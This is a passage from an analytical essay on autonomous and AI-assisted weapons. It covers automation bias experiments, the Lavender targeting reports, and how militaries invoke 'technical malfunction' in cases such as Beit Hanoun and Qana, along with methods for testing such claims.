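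Two other critics, Schwarz and Renic (2025), doubted in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that comparing people and machines helps the moral debate at all. This goes too far, because a commander still has to choose between a patrol with software, a patrol without it and a machine on its own, and can compare their results. Bo's argument is a good reason to test all three.

Heller also wrote that we want people in the loop only if we cannot trust the weapon, but a person who is less accurate than the software can still improve the result. Suppose the software proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. A reviewer rejects six of the ten wrong targets and nine of the 90 right ones. The reviewer has misjudged 13 targets and the software only ten, but the army now attacks 85 targets, of which four are wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 10 to 4.7 per cent. This works because the reviewer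 notices things that the software missed. A reviewer who distrusted the software and rejected 40 targets at random would leave, on average, six wrong targets among 60. There would be fewer wrongful attacks, but the error rate would still be 10 per cent.

### Do people catch the software's mistakes?

Much of the legal debate assumes that they don't, because of automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when it is good. The Patriot crews of 2003 are a standard example of too much trust. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of too little, because the crew did not act on the ship system's correct record. That reading is a little strong, since some of the crew may have misread the numbers rather than distrusted them.

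Kahn and colleagues tested both tendencies with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same experiment in 2022. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice that the instructions attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was wrong in half of the advice conditions.

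The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer themselves.

| Outcome | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of switching to the wrong answer when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer after correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

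The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow bad advice. They also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public hardly reacted to this description. The cadets' training may explain the difference, but they had also done better in the practice rounds and knew more about AI. Adjusting statistically for these factors did not remove the difference.

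The 44 and 45 per cent figures seem to be weaker evidence of algorithm aversion than Kahn and colleagues suggest, because they appear to include rounds in which a cadet's first answer was already right and agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to change. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, one would expect about 524 such rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 516. Kahn and colleagues do warn that some participants may simply have been confident in their first answer. The figure for following bad advice is more useful.

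The experiment may also understate automation bias in real use. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An analyst who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has much more reason to stop checking than a cadet in a twelve-minute survey.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study with a more realistic task, Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail about the evidence. Shereshevsky reports no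 sign of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

These results are hard to reconcile with an account that Bo cites, in which an Israeli source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target that the Lavender system proposed in Gaza, mostly to check that the person was male. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. But the experiment and the source's account could both be accurate. The participants in the experiment had no queue of thousands of targets and no commander demanding more. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), which published the study's abstract, also wondered whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching.

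The Israeli experiment measured willingness to approve strikes, not accuracy. Distrusting software is a mistake if the software is right more often than the intelligence officer. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* describes simulated decisions about lethal force in which people did not always consider the AI's data. Together, the experiments suggest that people do not automatically obey software, but the results do not establish how often a tired team in a real war would catch its errors.

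### Revenge and refusal

Obedience is a kind of reliability, but whether it protects civilians and prisoners depends on the order. A robot will not shoot a prisoner in revenge for a friend's death, as a soldier might, but it will obey a commander's order to shoot the prisoner unless someone has programmed it to refuse.

On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, a US Army helicopter pilot, landed between the soldiers and a group of fleeing villagers, and told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked. He persuaded other pilots to fly the villagers out, and his report of the killing helped stop it. Thompson had not been ordered to kill anyone, but some soldiers on the ground refused to shoot. Many others took part. The massacre therefore supports both sides of the argument about obedience.

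Heller gives more weight to the soldiers who obeyed. He argues that engineers could program a weapon never to attack anything it identifies as civilian, and prevent commanders from overriding this rule. Ronald Arkin's ethical governor would have worked similarly. Soldiers can disobey an unlawful order, but Heller thinks the number of civilian massacres shows that they usually obey. He cites a project that counts 20 places where armed groups deliberately kill more than 1,000 civilians a year.

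But a count of massacres leaves out the orders that soldiers refused and those that commanders never gave because they expected a refusal. A commander who uses soldiers to destroy a village needs dozens of them to take part and the rest to keep quiet, while one who uses robots might need only a few technicians.

Whether a robot would block an unlawful attack also depends on how it labels people. Before the attack on My Lai, officers had told the soldiers that the civilians would have left for market and that anyone still there was the enemy or a sympathiser. If somebody entered that assumption into a robot's target profile, the robot would classify every villager as a fighter, and its rule against attacking civilians would never apply. Thompson could see from above that the people were old men, women and children. A good classifier might detect that too, but a government that intends a massacre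 usually controls the software.

People who approve targets chosen by software can still want revenge. According to another reader's comment on Schneier on Security, participants in the Israeli experiment who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

A fair test of obedience would therefore include unlawful orders as well as lawful ones. Testers could ask the machine's crew to change a civilian label or widen a target profile, then note whether the system blocks the change, how many people have to consent, and whether the system logs the change. Soldiers could face a similar order in an exercise.

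### Tolerable risk and the right to decide

Any weapon will make some mistakes, so someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare this decision to one in engineering. Every bridge has some chance of collapsing, and a society sets the level of risk it will tolerate. If the builders meet that standard and the bridge still falls, there may be nobody who deserves blame. Similarly, they argue, an army may use an imperfect autonomous weapon if the risks are low enough and fairly distributed. They add that governments are responsible for regulating how companies design and make these weapons.

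Fairness requires more than reducing total deaths. Suppose (the figures are invented) that clearing a town with soldiers would kill five soldiers and four civilians, while sending robots would kill no soldiers and six civilians. Total deaths would fall from nine to six, but the army would have made its own soldiers safer by increasing the danger to civilians by half, and those civilians get little benefit. Using robots would be much easier to defend if they killed three civilians. Even then, a fault shared by all the robots could concentrate all the risk on one neighbourhood.

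This argument fits the way people already regulate aircraft and medicines. Its weakness is that civilians in enemy territory have no say in the level of risk, whereas people who use a bridge can at least vote for the government that inspects it. The state that sets the limit on that risk also has soldiers who benefit from a higher limit.

Some critics would object even if the risks were low and fair. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, accept for the sake of argument that machines may be more precise and follow the law better than people. They still oppose weapons that no person meaningfully controls, because a soldier who may lawfully kill an enemy is also free not to. They regard this freedom as part of human dignity and essential to keeping some humanity in war. A machine that attacks every lawful target would use all the force the law allows.

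Heller questions how much a soldier's capacity for mercy should count in this comparison. Most killing in modern war happens at a distance, where a pilot or artillery crew has little chance to show mercy, and he cites figures suggesting that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. He also retells a Second World War story about British soldiers at Anzio who scared off a German enjoying the spring weather instead of shooting him. Their sergeant was annoyed because the man could now tell his friends where the British trenches were. In Heller's view, sparing one enemy can lead to other deaths later.

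Heller's examples weaken the claim that human choice makes war much more humane in practice, but they do not establish who is entitled to make the choice. One can consistently believe that a machine would kill fewer civilians and that a person should still decide each killing, just as one might want a human jury even if software convicted fewer innocent people. But anyone who takes this view should accept that some civilians will die because of it, without having agreed to it, if the machine really would halve civilian deaths without increasing the number of attacks.

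### The dispute over AI models in 2026

In early 2026, the US government and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, quarreled publicly over what level of reliability is acceptable. The US military was using Anthropic's AI model Claude, and the company refused to drop restrictions that prohibited its use for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* reports that the Pentagon had never done this to a US company before. Anthropic sued, and in March the military was still using Claude while phasing it out over six months.

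Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that the leading AI models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons in the future. The Pentagon objected to a supplier restricting what the military could lawfully do. It could hold that position without believing that the models were ready, so the designation is not evidence that its own tests had found them reliable.

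Neither position provides a measured error rate for a particular task. A general-purpose model that summarises intelligence reports is very different from the small classifier on a drone, and the failure rate of one is little help in predicting the other's. If an army connected many weapons to the same general-purpose model, every weapon would share its faults, and a new version could change how all of them behaved on the same day.

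## Recognising the ways technical failure is used as an excuse

Weapons do fail, so a technical fault is a believable explanation for almost any death they cause, even one that happened for another reason. People who want to avoid blame can misuse this explanation in four ways. Conversely, an opponent can call a real malfunction a crime. All five could happen at the invented checkpoint where a gun on a mast kills a driver.

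| Move | At the checkpoint |
|---|---|
| Calling an intended killing a malfunction | The lieutenant lowers the speed setting to kill a man he knows, then reports a radar fault |
| Calling an accepted risk an error | Commanders know that the gun mislabels one loaded family car in a hundred, leave it switched on, and call the death an unforeseeable error |
| Moving the blame down or out | Headquarters ignored warnings about wet connectors, but blames the sergeant on duty or the company that made the radar |
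| Blaming hacking or jamming | The lieutenant says that enemy interference corrupted the speed reading |
| The reverse: calling a real malfunction a crime | A connector fails, the gun kills the driver, and the other side announces that soldiers executed him |

The lieutenant has to lie about the facts, but the commanders may not have to, because the gun did mislabel the car. An investigator who checks only for a fault might catch the lieutenant but would miss the commanders.

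### Twelve shells on Hamad Street

At about 5.35 am on 8 November 2006, Israeli artillery shells began to land on a residential street in Beit Hanoun, a town in northern Gaza. Twelve fell in about half an hour, killing 19 civilians, 18 of them from one extended family, and wounding more than 50. Israeli troops had left the town a day earlier, after a week-long operation.

Israel suggested a technical error the same day. It later said its artillery had fired 24 shells at two places outside the town to deter rocket launches. By this account, the first 12 landed correctly, but six of the next 12 fell 450 metres away because of a "rare and severe failure" in the fire-control system, which works out where to aim. About 15 months after the shelling, the military's chief lawyer decided not to take legal action against anyone. The published reasons were that the shelling of civilians was unintentional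 and that the fault was too rare to link the deaths legally to anyone's conduct.

The UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the high-level fact-finding mission to Beit Hanoun* disputes parts of this account. The mission, led by the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu, concluded that 12 shells, possibly 13, had hit the neighbourhood, and found no evidence of earlier shelling in a nearby field. Most residents had been asleep or at prayer, which would have been strange if heavy shells had just been landing 450 metres away. A Palestinian police bomb-disposal unit told the mission that six shells had come from the east and six from the south-east, which suggests two artillery batteries rather than the single battery in Israel's account.

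If the police were right about the directions, the official explanation is doubtful. A fault in one battery's equipment would not explain why a second battery hit the same street, unless both relied on the same bad data. But the police belonged to one side of the conflict, and the mission reached the town 18 months late. Israel had refused to cooperate with the mission, and its ambassador rejected the report's validity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Tutu*. Israel did not publish its own findings, so outsiders could not check whether the fault existed.

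Some survivors said they could believe in one stray shell but not in 12. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a wrong range setting sends every shell to the same wrong place. It is harder to explain why nobody stopped the firing for half an hour. The military's investigators seem to have noticed this too. According to press reports cited by the mission, they recommended that people track where shells fall instead of relying on the radar alone.

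The mission found evidence of "reckless disregard" for civilian life and raised the possibility of a war crime, but it did not conclude that Israel had meant to kill the family. It based the finding partly on reports that the military had cut the safety distance between its artillery targets and civilians from 300 metres to 100 earlier that year, although these shells can kill at up to 150 metres and wound at up to 300. A 450-metre error could have carried the shells into the street even under the old limit, so the change may not have caused these deaths. It is better evidence of how much risk commanders were prepared to take. On the public record, the deaths at Beit Hanoun look more like the result of a risk that commanders accepted and officials called an error than like a deliberate killing passed off as a malfunction.

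### A missile at a water point

On 13 July 2025 an Israeli strike hit people queueing for water in Nuseirat, in central Gaza. Ten people died, six of them children, according to hospital officials. Euronews (2025) reported that the army attributed the strike to a "technical malfunction". OPB's *At least 30 killed in Israeli strikes on Gaza* (2025) reports that the army said it was aiming at a militant, that the munition fell "dozens of meters from the target", and that it was examining the incident. A local witness, Ramadan Nassar, said that about 20 children and 14 adults had been in the queue.

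Mothership's *Israel military blames 'technical error' for airstrike that killed 6 Palestinian children* (2025), which relays BBC reporting, adds that witnesses saw a drone fire a missile into the crowd. This does not contradict the army's account, because from the ground a missile that has missed its target looks the same as one aimed at the queue. Witnesses can establish who died and roughly how, but not where the operator was aiming.

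If the missile missed by dozens of metres, as the army says, its intended target was only dozens of metres from some 34 people. Even proof that a part broke would not show whether the attackers knew about the queue, or what harm they expected from a missile that worked. The speed of the explanation is also a reason for caution. Video can show within minutes that a missile has missed, but engineers usually need longer to find out why, so a same-day statement about a "technical error" may mean little more than that the missile missed.

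### A known error rate

Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked people as suspected militants, is the best-known example of a risk that officers are said to have measured and accepted. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war and worked with AI targeting. They said the software scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it marked 37,000 people.

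About two weeks into the war, according to these officers, intelligence staff checked by hand several hundred of the people the software had marked. They found that it had been right about a link to Hamas in 90 per cent of cases, and the army then approved its general use. For supposed junior militants, the only remaining check was often whether the target was a man. The people the software was known to mark by mistake included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had the same name as a militant or had received a militant's old phone.

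If the 10 per cent error rate had applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. The true number could easily have been higher. One officer said that on days with too few targets they lowered the score needed for an attack, which would add people the software rated as less likely to be militants. Also, somebody with a link to Hamas is not necessarily a fighter. A source who had worked with the system's developers said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry whom he did not regard as militants. However, being on the list did not always lead to a strike.

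Two of the officers also said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. When the man on the list was not a militant, those deaths would have brought no military advantage.

The Israeli army, the IDF, denied nearly all of this in a statement to *The Guardian*. It said it uses no AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, that the supposed system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture, obtained by +972, in which an Israeli officer described ranking people by their likeness to known militants and choosing a threshold for attack. The officer also stressed that people make the final decision. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four Israeli digital tools, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact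 approximations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that nobody can fully judge the reports unless the army opens its systems to outsiders.

Every weapon has an error rate, and a commander who has measured it can plan better, so knowing the rate is not wrong in itself. The more serious allegation is that officers dropped checks that might have caught many of the mistakes, because they did not want to spend time on junior targets. "Mistakes were treated statistically," one source said. If that is true, the people who approved the procedure knew that it would kill many people by mistake, and they could not honestly call any one of those deaths unforeseeable, even though nobody could have known in advance which deaths would be mistakes.

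One officer defended the software much as Ronald Arkin argues for robots. The officer trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Removing anger from the choice of target may have prevented some revenge killings, but by this account it also made attacks on people nobody had checked easier to approve.

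Official language can hide an accepted risk without being false. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof recalls that the United States called the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital a "tragic incident" and the 2021 Kabul drone strike a "tragic mistake". Both descriptions are fair but incomplete, and they make it easy for the public to think of bad luck, even though the crew's superiors at Kunduz had skipped a required check.

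### From "technical malfunction" to three officers

On 9 March 2022 India fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan. It landed about 125 kilometres inside the country and damaged a wall, but hurt nobody. Two days later the Indian defence ministry blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance and ordered an inquiry, according to Kimball's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*.

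In August the explanation changed. The air force said that three officers had departed from standard procedures and were mainly responsible, and the government dismissed them, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). The ministry's March statement may have been an honest guess, but anyone who accepted it would have looked for a broken part instead of examining what the officers did.

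The second explanation may be incomplete too. If three officers can launch a cruise missile by mistake during maintenance, an engineer would ask why the missile and its procedures allowed this. The people who designed the safeguards or supervised the officers may share the blame. "Deviation from the Standard Operating Procedures" could mean gross carelessness, or a shortcut that everybody on the base took and senior officers tolerated. Without knowing which it was, outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals put the blame in the right place or only shifted it down the chain of command.

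An army can also blame equipment and the companies that make it. The US military's account of the 2003 Tornado shootdown, for example, emphasised the aircraft's transponder. A supplier may deserve the blame, but blaming the supplier becomes an excuse when the army knew about the defect, or chose settings that made the defect dangerous, and does not say so.

### Interference, and the opposite accusation

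Claims of hacking or jamming would be especially convenient for somebody trying to hide a crime. The enemy has an obvious motive to interfere, and interference may not leave physical evidence like the sheared pin that investigators found in the gun at Lohatla. An army can also refuse to release details by arguing that they would show the enemy which methods work.

The Patriot missile that killed US Navy pilot Nathan White in 2003 is a useful comparison because the interference appears to have been real. But the interference only partly explains his death, because the battery was also in automatic mode.

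The same applies when jamming cuts the link between a drone and its operator. The Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* points out that the law of war binds a commander who sends a drone swarm just as it binds one who orders an artillery strike. In Ukraine, where jamming is routine, a commander has to expect that a drone may lose its link. Enemy jamming may explain why nobody called off an attack, but it does little to explain why the commander launched a drone that would go on attacking without a link.

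Opponents have a reason to reject a true account of an accident, because a crime is more useful to them. Pakistan called the Indian missile launch a "flagrant violation" of its airspace, according to the news site see.mv. That was fair even if the launch was an accident, because the missile still crossed the border. The allegation that the Americans attacked the Kunduz hospital on purpose is closer to a real example of an accident being called a crime. The military investigators who rejected the allegation were examining their own side, but the detailed sequence of failures makes an accident much more likely than a deliberate attack.

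Secrecy makes this accusation harder to answer. If the fault at Beit Hanoun was real, Israel withheld evidence that could have supported its account, which left the survivors with little reason to believe that account.

### What changes when a program fires

When a soldier shoots someone with a rifle, at least one person knows who fired and usually why. That person may confess, and others nearby may talk, as the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson did at My Lai. Only about half of the troops surveyed in Iraq in 2006 said they would report a comrade for killing an innocent person, but a platoon has dozens of members, so one of them may still come forward. If someone changes a threshold before an autonomous weapon fires, perhaps only two or three people know, and they may be the people responsible.

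With no witness to question, outsiders could examine the weapon's code instead if they had access to it, as the US Congress's investigators did after Dhahran. A bereaved family or a foreign inquiry will rarely get that access. Most people who understand a weapon's software well enough to challenge an official account have worked for its maker or user, and their contracts or security clearances may stop them from speaking.

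Almost any large program contains defects, so a determined search after a killing will probably find one. The defect may be real but unrelated to the death. Learned classifiers make the excuse harder to assess. An investigator can test whether a written rule would have produced the shot, but an official's claim that a classifier mistook a carpet for a rocket launcher is plausible with little evidence, because such software is known to make strange mistakes.

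Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) concludes that the lack of meaningful human control leaves victims without recourse through criminal liability or command responsibility. That seems too sweeping, because people still choose the area, the targets and the thresholds, and a machine can record those choices more accurately than a frightened soldier remembers them. The Aegis record from the Vincennes was also correct on points that the crew got wrong.

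Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that responsibility stays with the people who decide when and how to use force. He adds that a commander who rejects AI that could reasonably reduce civilian harm is not innocent, because the commander accepts avoidable deaths to avoid moral risk. This is a fair warning against banning a weapon just because somebody might lie about it, but it applies only where good evidence shows that the weapon would reduce civilian harm, and that evidence is mostly missing.

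### Who gets the blame

The opposite injustice also occurs, when a person is blamed for a system's failure. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such people to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The nearest operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over the technology, and this protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's examples are civilian. In 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained from the reactor. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had ignored trouble with clogged filters for weeks, yet a headline two weeks later blamed the accident primarily on human error.

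In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. The plane's design had made his mistake harder to notice, because neither pilot could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning also stopped when the plane's angle became too extreme for the computer to process as valid data, and it started again whenever a pilot began to correct the problem. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft.

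Elish argues that reporters and investigators concentrate on the last person to touch the controls, though she does not claim that the operators made no mistakes. They do this most readily just after a widely reported accident, if the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it. They did not do so with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Those accidents became public only after months of inquiry had traced them to the software, and the technicians had no way to see that anything was wrong.

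A moral crumple zone protects the machine by shifting blame to a person, so it seems to be the opposite of a false malfunction claim, which protects a person by blaming the machine. In both cases, however, the people who wrote the requirements, bought the system or chose its settings can escape attention. A guilty operator can also abuse the idea of a crumple zone by claiming to be a scapegoat.

Experiments give some idea of how the public divides the blame. In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) first asked 145 people about accidents described identically except that the device was called either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". The word "robot" raised blame for the device by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. With 143 new participants, the increase was 0.35 points. Participants in the first experiment blamed the manager responsible for safety about equally in both versions.

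In their third experiment, 282 participants read about a military officer who ordered an operator to send an armed humanoid robot into a compound. The robot fired in unclear circumstances, and a civilian girl later died. Half the participants read that the robot was highly sophisticated, and half that it was less so. The table gives average blame on a scale from 1 to 7. The effect size, d, is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

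| Who received the blame | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 | 0.33 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 | 0.01 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 | 0.10 |

People blamed the sophisticated robot more but did not clearly blame the humans less. The experiment had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.33, so it could easily have missed a small drop in blame for the operator. In an earlier experiment with 164 people, described in the World Economic Forum's *We blame robots for work accidents when they're autonomous* (2019), participants also blamed robots for workplace accidents only if they believed the robots were autonomous.

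Other studies suggest that blame does shift between humans and machines. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found in three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public that people blamed a drone's operator less for civilian deaths as the drone's autonomy increased. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, tested 628 people across three studies of driving, medicine and war. In the third, the more participants blamed one of two agents, human or machine, the less they blamed the other. Dawtry and Callan's results may differ because the officer in their scenario ordered the robot into the compound in both versions, so making the robot more sophisticated did not remove a human decision.

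Research on self-driving cars fits Elish's account better. Awad, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues found in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) that participants blamed the car industry less when a human and a machine shared control and both made mistakes, but not when only the machine made a mistake. A manufacturer might therefore benefit from having a person at the controls, even one who could do little.

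An officer who exaggerates a weapon's autonomy could probably shift some blame away from its operator, but if Dawtry and Callan's results hold outside the laboratory, people would still blame the humans more than the robot. These averages don't measure how readily people believe a false report of a malfunction, because participants judged accidents and mistakes that the researchers described to them. In a real case, the army usually gives the first description. India's "technical malfunction" remained the official explanation for more than five months.

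## Testing a claim that a killing was a technical error

An army that blames a killing on a technical error is claiming that something failed, that the failure caused the death, and that nobody intended the death or knowingly risked it. An investigator has to test each claim separately, because a checkpoint gun could have a faulty radar on the same day that a lieutenant uses the gun to commit murder.

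The retired Royal Air Force lawyer Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, listed questions for the inquiry into a strike on an Iranian school, and wanted nobody who might be implicated to help run it. Many of his questions fit into eight steps that apply to most weapons:

1. Secure the weapon's remains and its records before anyone clears the site or overwrites a file. Fragments can identify the munition, and sometimes its fuse and owner. Logs can show the settings and who changed them. Neither shows why somebody chose the target. People can also plant fragments, or edit a log unless its design reveals later changes.
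2. Establish the point aimed at. For a guided missile this means the coordinates that the crew entered, and for a gun its direction and elevation. An autonomous weapon may have only a search area and a target profile. This step can show that a weapon went where people sent it, but not whether they knew who was there.
3. Measure the distance between the point aimed at and the point hit. If they are the same, a fault in flight did not cause the strike. If they are far apart, something went wrong with the weapon or its data, or the attackers have lied about where they were aiming.
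4. Look for repeated strikes. One wrong setting could explain all 12 shells at Beit Hanoun, so the number of hits settles little by itself. But if later shots followed people as they ran, a fixed wrong setting cannot explain them.
5. Find out what the attackers knew or could have seen. Boothby asks which maps and images the planners used, which they ignored, and whether any doubts reached the people who decided. If the weapon carried a camera, he asks whether an attentive operator would have seen signs of a school and steered away. A recording proves what was on the screen, not what the operator noticed.
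6. Try to reproduce the fault with the same software version, settings and inputs. Success shows that the fault could have caused the death, not that it did. Failure proves little if the fault comes and goes, since a wet connector may have dried out by the time an engineer tests it.
7. Compare the claim with the weapon's known failures. Maintenance files may show that other guns of the type have done the same thing. That makes the claim more believable, but it also raises the question of why the army was still using the gun. The details have to match, because a fault that makes shells fall short cannot explain an overshoot.
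8. Examine what people did afterwards. A lieutenant who really believed that his radar had failed would presumably have switched off the gun and warned other checkpoints. Missing files and changing stories are suspicious, although innocent people also panic, guess and protect secrets.

Boothby adds a question about enemy interference. If there is evidence of it, should the attackers have recognised it before they fired?

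### How far a weapon normally misses

Even a working gun does not put every shell in the same place. Engineers describe the spread by a distance, C, within which half of all rounds land, measured from the aim point. They call it the circular error probable. If the rounds scatter equally in all directions and follow the usual bell curve, the chance that a round misses by more than a distance r is

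`chance of a miss beyond r = 0.5^((r/C)²)`

At r = C this gives one half, as it should. Because the formula squares the distance, large misses quickly become very rare. For a weapon with a C of 50 metres:

| Miss of more than | r/C | Chance for one round |
|---|---|---|
| 50 metres | 1 | 1 in 2 |
| 100 metres | 2 | 1 in 16 |
| 150 metres | 3 | 1 in 512 |
| 200 metres | 4 | About 1 in 65,000 |

If a single round from this weapon lands 200 metres away, ordinary scatter is almost certainly not the reason. The crew may have entered the wrong coordinates, the guidance may have failed, or somebody may have aimed at the place it hit. The formula gives only the chance that ordinary scatter would carry a round that far, which is 1 in 65,000. It cannot distinguish between the other explanations, so this figure is not the chance that the attackers are innocent.

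The more rounds the crew fires, the more likely it is that at least one misses by more than 100 metres. With 36 rounds the chance is 90 per cent, so one such miss would be unremarkable.

The value of C matters even more. If it is really 100 metres because the gun is worn or the range is long, the chance of a 200-metre miss rises from 1 in 65,000 to 1 in 16. An investigator therefore needs a value measured for that weapon at that range. An error in allowing for wind is a separate problem because it moves all the shells the same way instead of spreading them out.

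### From error to intent

Evidence can make intent more or less likely without proving it. The standard way to calculate this uses odds:

`new odds of intent = old odds × (chance of the evidence if deliberate ÷ chance of the evidence if an error)`

Suppose that one in 20 killings at checkpoints like the lieutenant's is deliberate (all the figures here are invented). The odds that a killing was deliberate are 1 to 19. An investigator then finds in the gun's log that somebody lowered the speed setting shortly before the car arrived. The investigator might expect this in half of deliberate killings but only one in 20 errors, so the change is ten times as likely if the killing was deliberate. The odds become 10 to 19, a probability of 34 per cent.

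The starting odds are called the prior, and the result depends heavily on them:

| Share of such killings assumed to be deliberate | Probability of intent after seeing the log |
|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 5% |
| 1 in 20 | 34% |
| 1 in 2 | 91% |

A friendly inquiry might start from the top row and an enemy government from the bottom one, and they could reach different conclusions without either making an arithmetic mistake. Past cases can also give a misleading prior. If earlier killers successfully blamed their equipment, their crimes were recorded as errors, and each new claim of error looks more believable than it should. Investigators can avoid part of this problem by publishing how strongly each piece of evidence favours intent and letting readers choose their own prior.

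They should multiply the figures for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. They should also include more than two explanations in the calculation. For example, the lieutenant might have lowered the setting after a warning about a car bomb, which might well have been reckless but would be neither murder nor a technical fault.

### Qana, 1996

On 18 April 1996, Israeli artillery shelled a United Nations compound at Qana, in southern Lebanon, where more than 800 civilians had taken shelter. More than 100 of them died. In *Letter dated 7 May 1996 from the Secretary-General*, UN secretary-general Boutros-Ghali (1996) sent the Security Council a report by his military adviser, the Dutch major-general Franklin van Kappen.

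About 15 minutes before the shelling, fighters from the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had fired a mortar from a spot 220 metres from the centre of the compound. Israeli officers told van Kappen that a battery of four guns had fired 38 shells at the mortar and that a few had overshot. They said a third of the shells had proximity fuses, which detonate a shell in the air and are often used against people. The rest had impact fuses, they said, and the crews had fired the two types in random order.

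Van Kappen's team found 36 impacts. Two were strays, and the others formed two groups whose centres were about 140 metres apart:

| Where the shells landed | Impact fuses | Proximity fuses |
|---|---|---|
| South of the compound, towards the mortar | 16 | 1 |
| In, above or very close to the compound | 8 | 9 |

In *A most painful lesson*, the US Army artillery officer Williams (2016) rejects the charge of intent, but his figures make a simple overshoot very hard to believe. Artillery shells scatter mainly in distance rather than sideways. At this range, about 12 kilometres, half should land within 29 metres of their average distance. The chance that any one shell flies 140 metres too far is therefore below 1 in 1,000, yet 17 landed on or near the compound. The shells fell in two groups, each with normal scatter, so the guns seem to have fired at two different settings.

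The distribution of the fuses does not fit the Israeli account either. If the crews had mixed the fuse types at random, the chance of finding no more than one of the ten proximity fuses in the southern group would be about 1 in 300. Witnesses also noticed the fire shift from the mortar site to the compound.

Van Kappen concluded that gross technical or procedural errors were unlikely to have caused the shelling, though he could not rule them out completely. Israel's director of artillery, Brigadier-General Dan Harel, then brought corrections to New York. He said that a pin on a map had marked the compound about 100 metres too far north and that staff had not allowed for the compound's size, so they had estimated its distance from the target at about 350 metres, when it was 180. According to the Yale law professor Reisman, in *The Lessons of Qana*, Israeli rules ordinarily prohibited shelling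 within 300 metres of a UN post. The map error could explain why headquarters gave permission to fire. As van Kappen pointed out, it does not explain the two groups, and Harel could not explain them.

Harel also said that the army had reported the fuse mix the wrong way round, and that two thirds of the fuses had been proximity fuses. This fits the craters less well than the first version, because van Kappen's team identified only ten proximity fuses among 34 shells. But workers had destroyed evidence by clearing the compound immediately to deal with the casualties.

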